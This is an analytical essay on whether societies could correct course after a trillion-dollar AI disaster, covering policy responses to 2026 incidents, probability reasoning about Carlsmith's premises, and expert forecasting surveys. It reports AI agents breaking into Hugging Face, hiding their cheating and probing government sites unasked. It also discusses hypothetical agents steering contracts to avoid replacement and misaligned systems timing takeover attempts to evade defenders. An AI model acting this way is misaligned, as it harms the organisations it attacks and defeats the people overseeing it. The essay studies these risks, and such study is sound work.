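| Condition | Single attack | Accumulated losses | Embedded system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early enough | Yes, if the model hasn't spread | Probably, though many systems are still at large | Yes, but removal gets costlier every month |
| Visceral | Very | For some victims | Hardly |
| Sudden | Yes | No, it takes two years | No |
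| Surprising | Yes | It looks like more cybercrime | Yes, if investigators prove it |
| Blamed on AI | Probably within weeks | In a small share of cases | Only after someone tests the agents |
| Turns people against AI development | Yes, unless they blame a rival state | They may blame criminals and poor security | They may blame the suppliers but still need the agents |
| Policy ready | Bills for emergency shutdowns, less for lasting limits | Better security | Audits, but no quick way to replace the agents |

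Only the single attack does well on most of them. The damage is the same in all three cases, so we can infer little about the response from the size of the loss.

Officials and AI researchers may also find different things alarming. If AI purchasing agents were found to be choosing contracts to make themselves harder to replace, a researcher would probably be very worried, but a minister might see only a dispute between some companies and their software supplier. Intelligence agencies could help by telling leaders beforehand which events would be signs of danger.

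### How restrictions weaken

Restrictions adopted after a crisis may not last. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on American banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in 2023. The *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig explosion killed 11 workers in 2010 and led to stricter rules for offshore wells in 2016. The government loosened those rules in 2019 and partly restored them in 2023.

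Even restrictions backed by a national vote can be repealed. After Three Mile Island, Swedes voted in a referendum to phase out nuclear power. Parliament set a deadline of 2010, but repealed the phase-out that year.

It is hard to say how often this happens, because researchers mostly study well-known cases, and a rule that stays in force attracts less attention than one that lobbyists dismantle. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik plausibly argues that reforms last when they break up the interests that opposed them and lead companies to make investments that depend on the new rules. For example, shipowners who had paid for double-hulled tankers did not want to compete with cheaper single-hulled ones.

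A ban on training powerful models would give few companies a reason to defend it, and the companies it restrained would have strong reasons to lobby against it. The ban would also look less necessary with each year that passed without another disaster. A requirement for secure data centers or outside inspection might last longer, because companies that had paid for these things would want their rivals to pay too. But such a requirement would do less than a ban to stop misaligned systems if nobody knew how to inspect for bad objectives.

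### Responses that miss the cause

Governments could respond vigorously to a wave of AI attacks without solving the underlying problem. The natural response is to buy better defenses, and many of these will be AI systems. The American executive order on powerful models is already a step in this direction. According to FAS, it provides for "trusted partners" to get early access to such models, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

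This could save a lot of money and perhaps lives, but it could also give AI systems access to more hospitals, banks and power companies. Defensive models trained by the same methods as the models that caused the damage might have the same flaw. Ordinary precautions don't carry this risk. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a security executive at a September hearing described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

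Governments may also be tempted to punish a single company. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and called its leaders' decisions reckless, as Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI may deserve punishment, but Anthropic, Meta and Google models also broke into real systems during tests, so a penalty on OpenAI alone would leave most of the developers involved unchanged. After the single attack, a government could bankrupt the developer, only for competitors to hire its staff and continue with similar methods.

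Lawmakers can also write rules too narrowly. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models inside companies as well as public releases. The 2026 break-ins support this, since they happened during testing. Rules for large American developers would not cover foreign companies or anyone running an open-weight model. If those models are a year behind the best ones, they would catch up about a year after the leading developers stopped, unless other countries joined in the restrictions.

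Rivalry makes restrictions harder to agree on and maintain. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country may fear losing a military advantage. At the Senate hearing, Joni Ernst warned that China wouldn't pause if the United States did, while Ruben Gallego doubted that a government which tightly controls the internet would let rogue agents operate freely. Gallego has a point, because a misaligned system threatens the Chinese government too, but each side would still have to verify that the other had stopped. Antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down in September, four subscribers to AI services sued them, along with Google and SpaceXAI, for allegedly coordinating.

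### What followed the 2026 incidents

The break-ins of 2026 were a small test of the feedback loop. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Chris Painter, the president of METR, told them that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in compromising Hugging Face and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating. So lawmakers had a clear account of what went wrong from people who had studied it.

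Members of both parties proposed the AI Kill Switch Act within three days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). Binding rules have come much more slowly.

| Response | Who can enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California laws on AI evaluators and auditors | The state | Signed in September |
| OpenAI's pauses in training | OpenAI alone | Two since July |
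| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges to slow down | The companies themselves | Facing an antitrust suit |
| White House accord with six companies | Nobody | Signed in September |
| Lawsuits against OpenAI | The courts, if the plaintiffs win | No reported ruling |
| Federal safety bills | The federal government, if they pass | None passed |
| OpenAI's proposed limits on capability | Nobody yet | Proposed on November 30 |
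| Britain's Manchester Compact | Nobody yet | Proposed on November 30 |

The California laws are the clearest binding response. They set up state systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These systems could make later rules work better, because mandatory audits require competent auditors, but they don't prevent anyone from building a dangerous model.

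At the federal level, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. President Trump instead gathered AI executives on September 29 to sign an accord that he called "morally binding." The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators, and refers only vaguely to future laws (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). At the event, the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

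Self-policing can have consequences for companies. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings affect their insurance premiums. But those companies also had a regulator that could close a plant, and the accord has no similar regulator behind it.

OpenAI's own actions went further than the accord. On September 25, it stopped training its latest models, the second such halt in three months, after its agents had probed US government websites in ways nobody had asked for. It promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later, it announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. Soares had predicted that developers who saw alarming behavior would retrain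 the model until the behavior disappeared and then continue, while Carlsmith expected a stronger reaction, at least in blatant cases. Pausing training and withholding a finished model is a stronger reaction than Soares predicted. But only OpenAI could decide how long these restrictions lasted, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Lawmakers have discussed making developers pay for the damage their systems do. The law professor Paul Ohm urged the Senate to consider strict liability for AI agents that kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. A House Democrat later drafted a bill to make suing developers easier, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability would help most when a developer can afford to pay for the harm. A legal advocacy group is asking a California court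 to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. Florida has gone further and wants a court to stop the company from developing new models without independent safeguards.

Two proposals made on November 30 are broader. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" between countries on human oversight, disclosure of incidents and independent checks.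 Britain plans to pursue it while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Either proposal could become a restriction, but neither has yet changed what a company may do.

The politics of AI may be shifting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The poll question combines fear of AI with complaints about data centers, so it doesn't show how many people want limits on powerful models. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house, and Democrats will have about 60% of the House and 56% of the Senate.

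### Why a trillion-dollar disaster could be different

In the 2026 incidents, nobody died and most people lost nothing. A disaster could easily produce a response that couldn't be predicted from such minor cases. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 and TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996, official commissions recommended better security at American airports. In September 2001, the government still hadn't finished a rule setting standards for the companies that screened passengers. Within ten weeks of the September 11 attacks, Congress had made screening a federal job, and it largely remains one 25 years later.

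Small incidents can also make later restrictions easier to pass. After a larger failure, lawmakers could vote on the bills that stalled in 2026 instead of drafting new ones. Sometimes a less damaging event also prompts more action than a more damaging one. Three senators were working on a bipartisan safety bill in September, and people familiar with the talks said the main motive was a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, as LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

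But people who have read about rogue agents for years may treat the accumulated losses as more of the same, which could weaken the response. Acting will also be more disruptive. OpenAI could pause a training run in September without closing any hospitals or shops. Restricting the embedded system would mean telling 2,000 large firms to give up the agents that fill their orders, and many of their employees and customers would side with the firms.

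## How assuming the disaster changes the odds of failure

Carlsmith's 40% applies only to futures in which the disaster has happened, and these differ from other futures in ways that affect the odds of recovery. Their governments and companies failed to prevent the disaster, which is evidence about how well they handle AI. The disaster may also have changed how they behave.

Arguments about warning shots often conflate these effects. One can consistently think that a disaster would make disempowerment more likely than it had seemed, reflect badly on the institutions involved, and also lead those institutions to do better.

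### What follows from the damage alone

An AI takeover would almost certainly cause over a trillion dollars in damage along the way. Learning that this much damage has occurred therefore rules out many safe futures but hardly any that end in disempowerment, so the chance of disempowerment must rise.

Of 100 futures in which the first three steps of the argument have come true, 65 contain the disaster on Carlsmith's numbers, and 40% of those 65, or 26, end in disempowerment. The chance of disempowerment is therefore 26% before the disaster. Once the disaster happens, the 35 futures without it are ruled out, and the chance rises to 26 out of 65, or 40%.

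The chance of disempowerment would rise even if governments were very good at correction. Similarly, learning that one room is on fire makes it more likely that the whole house will burn down, even with a very good fire department. If only 5 of the 65 disasters ended in disempowerment, the chance would rise from 5% to about 8%.

The disaster would be much worse news for someone who had doubted the first three steps. Carlsmith initially put the chance that all five steps would come true at 5.4%, and the disaster would raise it to 40%. Most of the increase comes from learning that APS systems exist and that people have deployed some with dangerous objectives.

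A few futures don't fit this arithmetic. Ben Garfinkel reviewed Carlsmith's draft for Open Philanthropy, and in a reply to Garfinkel's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Carlsmith concedes that AI systems could outgrow human institutions without doing any "damage." For example, they might build a thriving economy of their own and expand into space much faster than humans. These futures would cancel the increase only if disempowerment were as common without a disaster as with one, which would mean it occurred in 14 of the 35 disaster-free futures. But Carlsmith thinks nearly every story of AI catastrophe involves a trillion dollars of damage.

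### What the disaster reveals about the people who failed to prevent it

If an event happens more often in some kinds of world than in others, its occurrence is evidence about which kind this is. Because of this selection effect, a trillion-dollar disaster is unfavorable evidence about the society that suffers it.

Carlsmith gives three main reasons why the disaster might never happen: people would probably see quite a few smaller failures first and respond to them, the misaligned systems might be too limited to do that much harm, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid such a costly mistake. If the disaster happens anyway, none of these was enough to prevent it. The first matters most for what comes next, because the people who didn't respond well enough to the smaller failures now have to respond to a much larger one.

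To get a sense of how much this matters, imagine 1,000 societies where misaligned systems have become tempting to deploy. Some are responsive, meaning that they act on warnings, and the others are not.

| | Responsive | Unresponsive | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Societies | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a trillion-dollar disaster | 50% | 87.5% | 65% |
| Societies that suffer one | 300 | 350 | 650 |
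| Chance that correction then fails | 15% | 60% | 39% |
| Societies that lose control for good | 45 | 210 | 255 |

The totals come close to Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, but many other combinations would do so too.

Unresponsive societies make up 40% of the total to begin with, but 350 out of 650, or 54%, of those that suffer the disaster. Averaging the two failure rates with the updated shares gives 39%. Using the original shares would wrongly give (0.6 × 15%) + (0.4 × 60%) = 33%.

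The size of the selection effect depends on how much better responsive societies are at preventing disasters. If both kinds of society had disasters equally often, a disaster would not be evidence of how responsive a society is, and the chance of failure would stay at 33%. Suppose instead that 10% of responsive societies have a disaster, compared with 90% of unresponsive ones. Then 86% of the societies that have a disaster are unresponsive, and correction fails in 54% of cases. Yet only 225 of the 1,000 societies lose control for good, down from 255, because fewer disasters happen.

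Someone can therefore give a high figure for the fifth step and still be fairly optimistic about the whole problem. In Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, an anonymous software engineer put the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 10% and the chance of disempowerment after one at 90%. Multiplied, these give 9%, about a third of Carlsmith's 26%. The engineer expected warning shots and the response to them to prevent large failures. On that view, a trillion-dollar disaster would mean that the main defense had already failed.

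The example assumes that societies which are bad at preventing disasters are also bad at correcting them, and there is good reason to expect some connection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyzes prevention and recovery separately but warns that their causes may not be independent, since the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. But the two overlap only partly, because prevention depends heavily on AI developers, while correction can also draw on courts, armies and cloud companies. People who ignored minor incidents may also act after a major one, as Americans did on airport security after September 11.

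A disaster with no smaller failures before it would be weaker evidence that people don't respond to warnings, because they would have had none to ignore. It would suggest that AI was improving very fast, which is worrying for a different reason. But after the break-ins of 2026, it would be hard to claim that a disaster had come without warning.

Learning that AI caused the disaster could lower the estimated odds of failure, because it also shows that the investigation succeeded. Suppose investigators trace half of such disasters to misaligned AI, and correction fails in 30% of the traced cases and 50% of the others. The average failure rate is 40%, but someone who reads a report tracing the disaster to misaligned AI should use 30%.

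In *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of the reviewers, applies similar reasoning to the sixth step, that losing control would be a catastrophe. He expects people to fight hard against AI systems with terrible goals, and usually to win. The systems that do take over would then mostly be ones people hadn't tried very hard to stop, such as a system that increases economic output but gives too little weight to opera. Carlsmith disagrees because he thinks that in most of these futures people would have wanted to stop the takeover and been unable to. If so, a successful takeover is evidence that the systems were strong and doesn't imply that their goals were mild.

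### Whether the disaster would improve the response

A trillion-dollar disaster could be evidence that institutions are poor and still lead them to improve. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die this month than people at home because they tend to be seriously ill, even though treatment improves their chances of recovery.

Suppose the disaster frightens some of the 350 unresponsive societies into acting like responsive ones, so that their chance of failure drops from 60% to 15%. If this happens in 90 of them (about 26%), the overall chance of failure falls back to 33%, which cancels the bad news about their institutions. If it happens in half of them, the overall chance is 27%.

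Whether a disaster would change that many societies depends on politics, and the history of nuclear accidents and pandemics supports both answers. The disaster could also make a good response harder. After the single attack, officials would be trying to restore electricity and food supplies while deciding what to do about AI, and might be preparing for war with a country they wrongly blamed. If a fifth of the responsive societies became unresponsive under this strain, the disaster would have to improve about 43% of the unresponsive ones to bring failure back to 33%.

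Carlsmith's 40% estimate assumes the disaster has happened, so it should already include any improvement in how people respond. Lowering it because a disaster would alert people to the danger counts that improvement twice, and raising it because the disaster reflects badly on governments makes the same mistake. Either consideration could justify changing the estimate only if Carlsmith gave it too little weight.

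Even a very instructive disaster would be dangerous. In the example, every society that avoids a disaster keeps control, while a responsive society that suffers one still has a 15% chance of losing it. A disaster could lower the total danger only by preventing something worse later. Carlsmith thinks early warning shots are better than late ones, other things equal, but that is a reason to prefer small failures in weak systems to a trillion-dollar failure in strong ones.

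### How narrow the range of survivable disasters is

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares expects few AI systems to fall between doing a trillion dollars of damage and killing everyone, because what a system can accomplish may jump suddenly even while its thinking improves slowly. Someone who has worked out 90% of how a microscopic machine would behave can't build one that has 90% of the intended effect. Soares also suggests, in an analogy he calls poor, that a million hours of work by six-year-olds might be useless for a task that fourteen-year-olds would accomplish in the same time. If AI made a similar leap, it could go from harmless to unstoppable in a weekend.

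Soares adds that a trillion dollars is not such a huge sum these days and offers to use ten trillion instead. That narrows the range further, because a system has to do ten times as much damage to fall within it.

Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking of revising his estimate for the fifth step, since the trillion-dollar disaster and full disempowerment might be more closely linked than he had allowed. Aschenbrenner had imagined people shutting down a frightening rogue system, declaring a moratorium on others like it, and using safer AI to solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith similarly replied to him that only a narrow range of systems might be frightening enough to prompt a worldwide moratorium but too weak to win.

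The range could still be fairly wide if AI improves gradually. Carlsmith pointed out to Soares that a machine that can fly differs sharply from one that can't, yet the first airplanes traveled only hundreds of feet and didn't cross the Atlantic until much later. He expects researchers to have years of work with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem. Soares granted that someone 90% of the way to a design for microscopic machines could do many impressive things, though not save the world. By the same reasoning, an AI system that fell just short of being able to take over could still do enormous harm.

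The 2026 break-ins fit the gradual picture because the models involved could get into real companies' systems, and staff could still turn them off. But the break-ins caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage, so they are poor evidence about how much stronger a system would have to be to cause that much, or how soon it could then take over.

Many systems that are each too weak to do a trillion dollars of damage can also cause a disaster together. Soares's argument is about what one system can do, so it applies well to the single attack. It is much weaker when applied to the accumulated losses, where the average theft is $25 million and no system needs to be close to taking over the world.

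Weaker systems are easier to fight, but the same fault in many of them would be worrying. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that many different AI systems would fail in the same way. He expects them to hold one another in check, much as rival countries do, and puts the chance of disempowerment after the disaster at 20%. Carlsmith replies that the obvious reason they might fail together is that nobody has worked out how to build such systems without making them seek power. In that case, every developer would be making misaligned systems. These systems might well compete with one another, but that would help humans only if humans could keep up.

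The accumulated losses come from several developers' systems, which suggests the problem is widespread. The single attack could result from one developer's unusual mistake, in which case competitors' models might help with the defense.

### Disasters that leave no time to respond

Carlsmith's 40% estimate includes takeovers that pass a trillion dollars in damage without a pause in which people could respond. Excluding those cases gives the probability of failure when people do get to respond.

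Let *s* be the share of disasters that allow no response, and *f* the chance of failure in the rest. The overall chance of failure is

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*.

Suppose the total is 40%. If 20% of disasters allow no response, *f* is 25%. If 30% allow none, *f* is about 14%. If 40% allow none, *f* is zero, meaning people always succeed when they have a chance to respond.

Carlsmith gives no figure for *s*, but his exchange with Garfinkel suggests that it isn't tiny. He worries mostly about two kinds of future. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive advantage and take nearly all power. In the other, misaligned systems around the world gain power in different ways over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years. He is more optimistic about slower losses of control because people would be better able to notice and coordinate against them. A decisive advantage might leave no time to respond,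 but five years would leave some.

A reader persuaded by Soares that survivable disasters are rare should raise *s*, but should not lower *f* to keep the total at 40%, because the existence of unstoppable systems doesn't make governments any better at stopping the others. If *s* rises from 20% to 50% and *f* stays at 25%, the total rises to about 63%.

Much of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith could come from *s*. Suppose AI systems try to seize power at random times, on average once a year. Suppose also that for *t* years, the most capable systems can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't take over. Any attempt in those years causes a disaster that people have a chance to correct. After that, the next attempt succeeds. The chance of no attempt in those *t* years is *e*^(−*t*).

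| How long AI stays in the range | Share of disasters with no time to respond | Overall chance of failure, if people fail in 25% of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two years | 14% | 35% |
| One year | 37% | 53% |
| One month | 92% | 94% |

The table counts only the first disaster, and the rate of one attempt a year is invented, but it still covers most of the disagreement between Soares and Carlsmith. Soares's quick estimate for the fifth step is 95% and Carlsmith's is 40%, which corresponds to a range of about 19 months in the table. Two people with the same opinion of governments could arrive at either number by disagreeing about how fast AI will improve. Soares also has a lower opinion of governments than Carlsmith does, so the speed of progress doesn't have to explain the whole gap.

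People who have lived through a trillion-dollar disaster and are still in charge know that it was not a successful takeover. With *s* at 20%, they should put the chance of failure at 25%, almost the same as the 26% they would have given before the disaster. Learning that there is still time to act offsets the effect found in the first comparison. This case covers all three invented disasters, because each pauses with people still able to act.

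### What a contained disaster reveals about the AI

If people stop the system that caused the disaster, they may still be unable to stop others like it, though they will be tempted to conclude that they can. The system they stopped may have been unusually weak, or may have overestimated its chances of success.

If many AI systems would try to take power only when they thought they were likely to succeed, the first to try will often be one that overestimated its chances. In the same way, when bidders in an auction have to guess what an item is worth, the winner tends to be someone who guessed too high. The first system's failure is therefore good evidence about that system but much weaker evidence about more careful ones.

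More capable systems are also better at avoiding attempts that people would stop, as Carlsmith points out, so failed attempts are a biased sample of misaligned systems. Suppose 80 weak and 20 strong misaligned systems are in use, and each year a weak one has a 10% chance of trying to seize power and a strong one has a 1% chance. On average, weak systems make eight attempts a year and strong ones make 0.2, so about 98% of attempts come from weak systems. Defenders could defeat every attempt for several years without facing one by a strong system, even though a fifth of the systems are strong.

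The amount of damage is evidence in the opposite direction. A system that does a trillion dollars of harm has got past its developer's safeguards and probably many other defenses, and the better those defenses were, the more capable it had to be. Containing a system after that much damage is more impressive than catching one that tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, but it also means people came closer to losing.

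Waiting is also risky for a misaligned system. Its developer may replace it with a newer model that has different objectives, or people may improve their defenses before it acts. A system that expects this might try early even if its odds are poor. If many systems are in that position, people would see more failed attempts and have more chances to learn from them. But a system that expects to stay in use and gain authority over time, as the agents in the embedded case do, has less reason to hurry. By waiting, it can also observe how people stopped the system that failed.

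Responders could look for waiting systems directly. If they found that the attacker's objectives came from a common training method, they could examine every model trained that way, including those that had behaved well. The results would be much better evidence about whether other systems were waiting than the defeat of one attacker.

### Whether multiplying many premises understates the risk

Soares also objects to how Carlsmith reached the overall estimate. He thinks that breaking a prediction into many steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to give an answer that is far too low, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. For example, in August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Trump won it, although a 50% chance at each stage would have put his overall chance below 2%.

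People like to seem reasonably uncertain, so they avoid very high probabilities. If they give each step about 50%, six steps multiply to about 1.6% and three steps to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Soares notes that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two and suspects that the multi-step format influenced it more than the evidence did.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes full account of the earlier steps. Soares complains that people rarely adjust the later probabilities enough. When the first few surprising steps have happened, a common cause is probably at work, and the later steps should look much more likely than they did at the start.

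The example of the 1,000 societies shows this mistake on a small scale. The right calculation is 65% × 39%, or about 25.5%. Someone who forgot that disasters happen more often in unresponsive societies would use 33% instead of 39% and get about 21.5%, which is too low by roughly a sixth. If Carlsmith had made an error of the same proportion at each of steps two to five, the errors would compound, and correcting all four would roughly double the overall estimate, from 5.1% to about 10%.

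Carlsmith warned in the 2021 report that people may find it hard to imagine earlier premises being true and that adding premises can drive down the result. In an appendix, Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, giving them 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. This is a weak check, because Carlsmith had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises and tried to keep the answers consistent. Soares's own estimates do change with the format. He got 77% from three steps and 69% from six, and suspected that both were too low.

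In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith argues that some predictions require many separate things to happen. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it is right to multiply the probabilities of the parts. Stating the prediction as a single event would make it easier to overlook how much it requires. When several steps share a cause, Carlsmith thinks a good argument should name that cause and make it a separate premise. For Trump, that premise might have been that he was a very effective campaigner.

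Carlsmith suggests fast progress and general incompetence as possible common causes for AI. He thinks other factors look less connected. For instance, how hard it is to align an AI system has no obvious bearing on how well governments respond to a disaster.

Carlsmith is right that counting an argument's steps can't settle how many it should have. But Soares has a good case about the fourth and fifth steps, which share at least two likely causes, unresponsive institutions and fast progress. Carlsmith partly accepted this when he considered linking them more closely. Garfinkel had trouble separating the two steps for another reason. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or merely a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be much more alarming than others. He would rather have skipped the fourth step and estimated disempowerment directly. His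 estimates for the two steps, 50% and 30%, multiply to 15%.

Splitting a prediction into steps can also make the danger look too large. Soares points out that survival may require several things to go right. In his example, three requirements with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% leave a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answers that people might survive without meeting all three.

Correction after a disaster raises the same difficulty. Suppose people must trace the damage, shut down the systems, retrain them and impose lasting restrictions, and each step has an 80% chance of success. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 41% chance that all four steps succeed, and a 59% chance that correction fails. But a strict enough ban could make up for poor retraining, and a government that traces the cause quickly is probably also better at enforcing a shutdown. Both make 59% too high, just as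 a shared cause can make the product of the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises too low.

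## What forecasters expect after an AI disaster

Carlsmith's 40% is one person's judgment. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, asked larger groups related questions in two surveys from 2023. Participants were asked to suppose that AI had already done serious harm, then estimate the chance of a much worse catastrophe by 2100. The results seem to conflict, because after imagining a disaster, some experts became less worried and others more.

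### Two disasters within three years

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Half were skeptics, mostly "superforecasters," people with an unusually good record on short-range predictions. The other half were concerned specialists, including AI safety researchers. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

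The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Over the debate, the skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

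The researchers also asked what these estimates would be after "escalating warning shots," meaning two AI disasters by 2030. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second had to follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage, also within three days. Participants spent about ten minutes on this question and about an hour on a separate, fuller version. They also spent ten minutes on a question about a single disaster with more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage.

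| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Existential risk if it happens | Existential risk if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two disasters, ten-minute forecast | Concerned | 9% | 37% | 23.3% |
| | Skeptics | 0.2% | 0.32% | 0.1% |
| Two disasters, one-hour forecast | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |
| | Skeptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| One disaster, ten-minute forecast | Concerned | 17% | 32% | 22% |
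| | Skeptics | 3% | 0.25% | 0.1% |

All the figures are medians. The skeptics became more worried every time, though they thought the disasters very unlikely. The concerned group became more worried in both ten-minute forecasts but less worried in the one-hour forecast.

Answers given after an hour of thought deserve more weight than answers given after ten minutes. But the median of eleven answers is one person's answer, so it can shift a lot if a few people change their minds. Citing only the one-hour result makes these experts look more hopeful about warning shots than they were.

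The researchers calculated the last column from each person's other answers. If someone's overall estimate is *u*, the chance of the event is *c* and the estimate after the event is *h*, then the estimate without the event is

(*u* − *c* × *h*) / (1 − *c*).

For someone whose overall estimate is 25% and who answers 5% and 17%, this comes to about 25.4%. The table has 23.4% because each column is a separate median, often from a different person. So we can't tell from the drop from 23.4% to 17% how many of the eleven became less worried.

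A disaster may have seemed reassuring to the concerned participants because they expected governments and the public to respond to it. Six of them lowered their overall estimates during the project, three partly because governments and the public were responding more to AI risk. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and AI risk was suddenly in the news. One of the three lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%. The group's median estimate was 18% if the United States adopted at least five of twelve proposed AI policies by 2030, and 28% if it didn't. An estimate of 17% after two disasters is about what you would expect if they thought the disasters would lead to policies like these.

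The same group was most worried by a war between major powers. Its median forecast was 40% with such a war and 19% without one. If a government blamed the single attack on a rival state and went to war, these experts might well become more worried than before, however strict the new AI laws were.

### Losing a vote, a bank account or the internet

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people about the best early signs of AI-caused extinction and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. In July 2023 they put the most promising questions to 11 concerned experts and eight skeptical superforecasters. They defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000 by 2100 with AI as a direct cause. On average, the experts estimated its probability at 17% and the superforecasters at 0.25%. Each expert saw a random selection of questions,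 so only four to six experts answered each one.

One question concerned an "administrative disempowerment warning shot." It would occur if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any of these things:

- froze assets affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of economic output for more than a year
- kept at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election
- restricted the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
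- limited internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restricted more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

On average, five experts gave a trillion-dollar disaster caused by power-seeking AI a 37% chance of happening and thought it would make extinction 1.9 times as likely as they had first estimated. That would raise a starting estimate of 17% to about 32%. They thought extinction was more than twice as likely with the disaster as without it. One expert tripled their estimate, and the other four raised theirs by a factor of about 1.6 on average.

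The superforecasters' average estimate rose thirteenfold, but one forecaster, who went from 0.1% to 10%, accounts for nearly all of the increase. The other seven forecasters' average estimate didn't change.

### Why the experts answered differently

McCaslin and colleagues drew their experts from the candidate list for the first study, so the two groups probably had similar views. But only five people answered this question, so chance could explain much of the difference in results. The five who happened to get it may have had an unusually low opinion of how society responds to warnings.

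The events also differ in whether correction has already failed. After a disaster that kills 100,000 people in three days, governments may still respond effectively. But if AI systems have frozen people's assets for over a year, either nobody has been able to reverse the freeze or nobody with the power to do so has wanted to. That failure makes it reasonable to be more worried afterward.

An incident would also change forecasters' estimates more if they had not expected it. The experts thought it 66% likely that a leading lab's AI would behave deceptively in a costly incident by 2030, and such an incident would raise their extinction estimate by only a tenth. The superforecasters thought it 32% likely, and it would roughly triple their estimate.

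Finally, participants could answer according to what a disaster would cause or what it would reveal. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their wording allowed both readings and believe most people considered everything the event would reveal. Sensible people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Another question supposed that evaluators had found leading models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being turned off. One skeptic raised their estimate from 0.5% to 5%, reasoning that this would mean developers were building systems that are hard to control. A concerned participant lowered theirs from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous system that capable would be unlikely to show testers its abilities, so one that revealed them was probably aligned.

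### How far these questions are from the correction premise

Neither warning-shot question assumes anything close to a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI. The second of the two escalating disasters requires either $10 billion of damage, which is about 1% of Carlsmith's threshold, or 100,000 deaths, which roughly equals the whole threshold if deaths count as damage. The forecasters had to give one answer covering both conditions.

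Forecasters also had to include misuse. An attack by a terrorist who used AI to build a much deadlier biological weapon would count if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers agreed that the death toll would have been below the threshold without recent AI. Carlsmith's damage condition excludes misuse.

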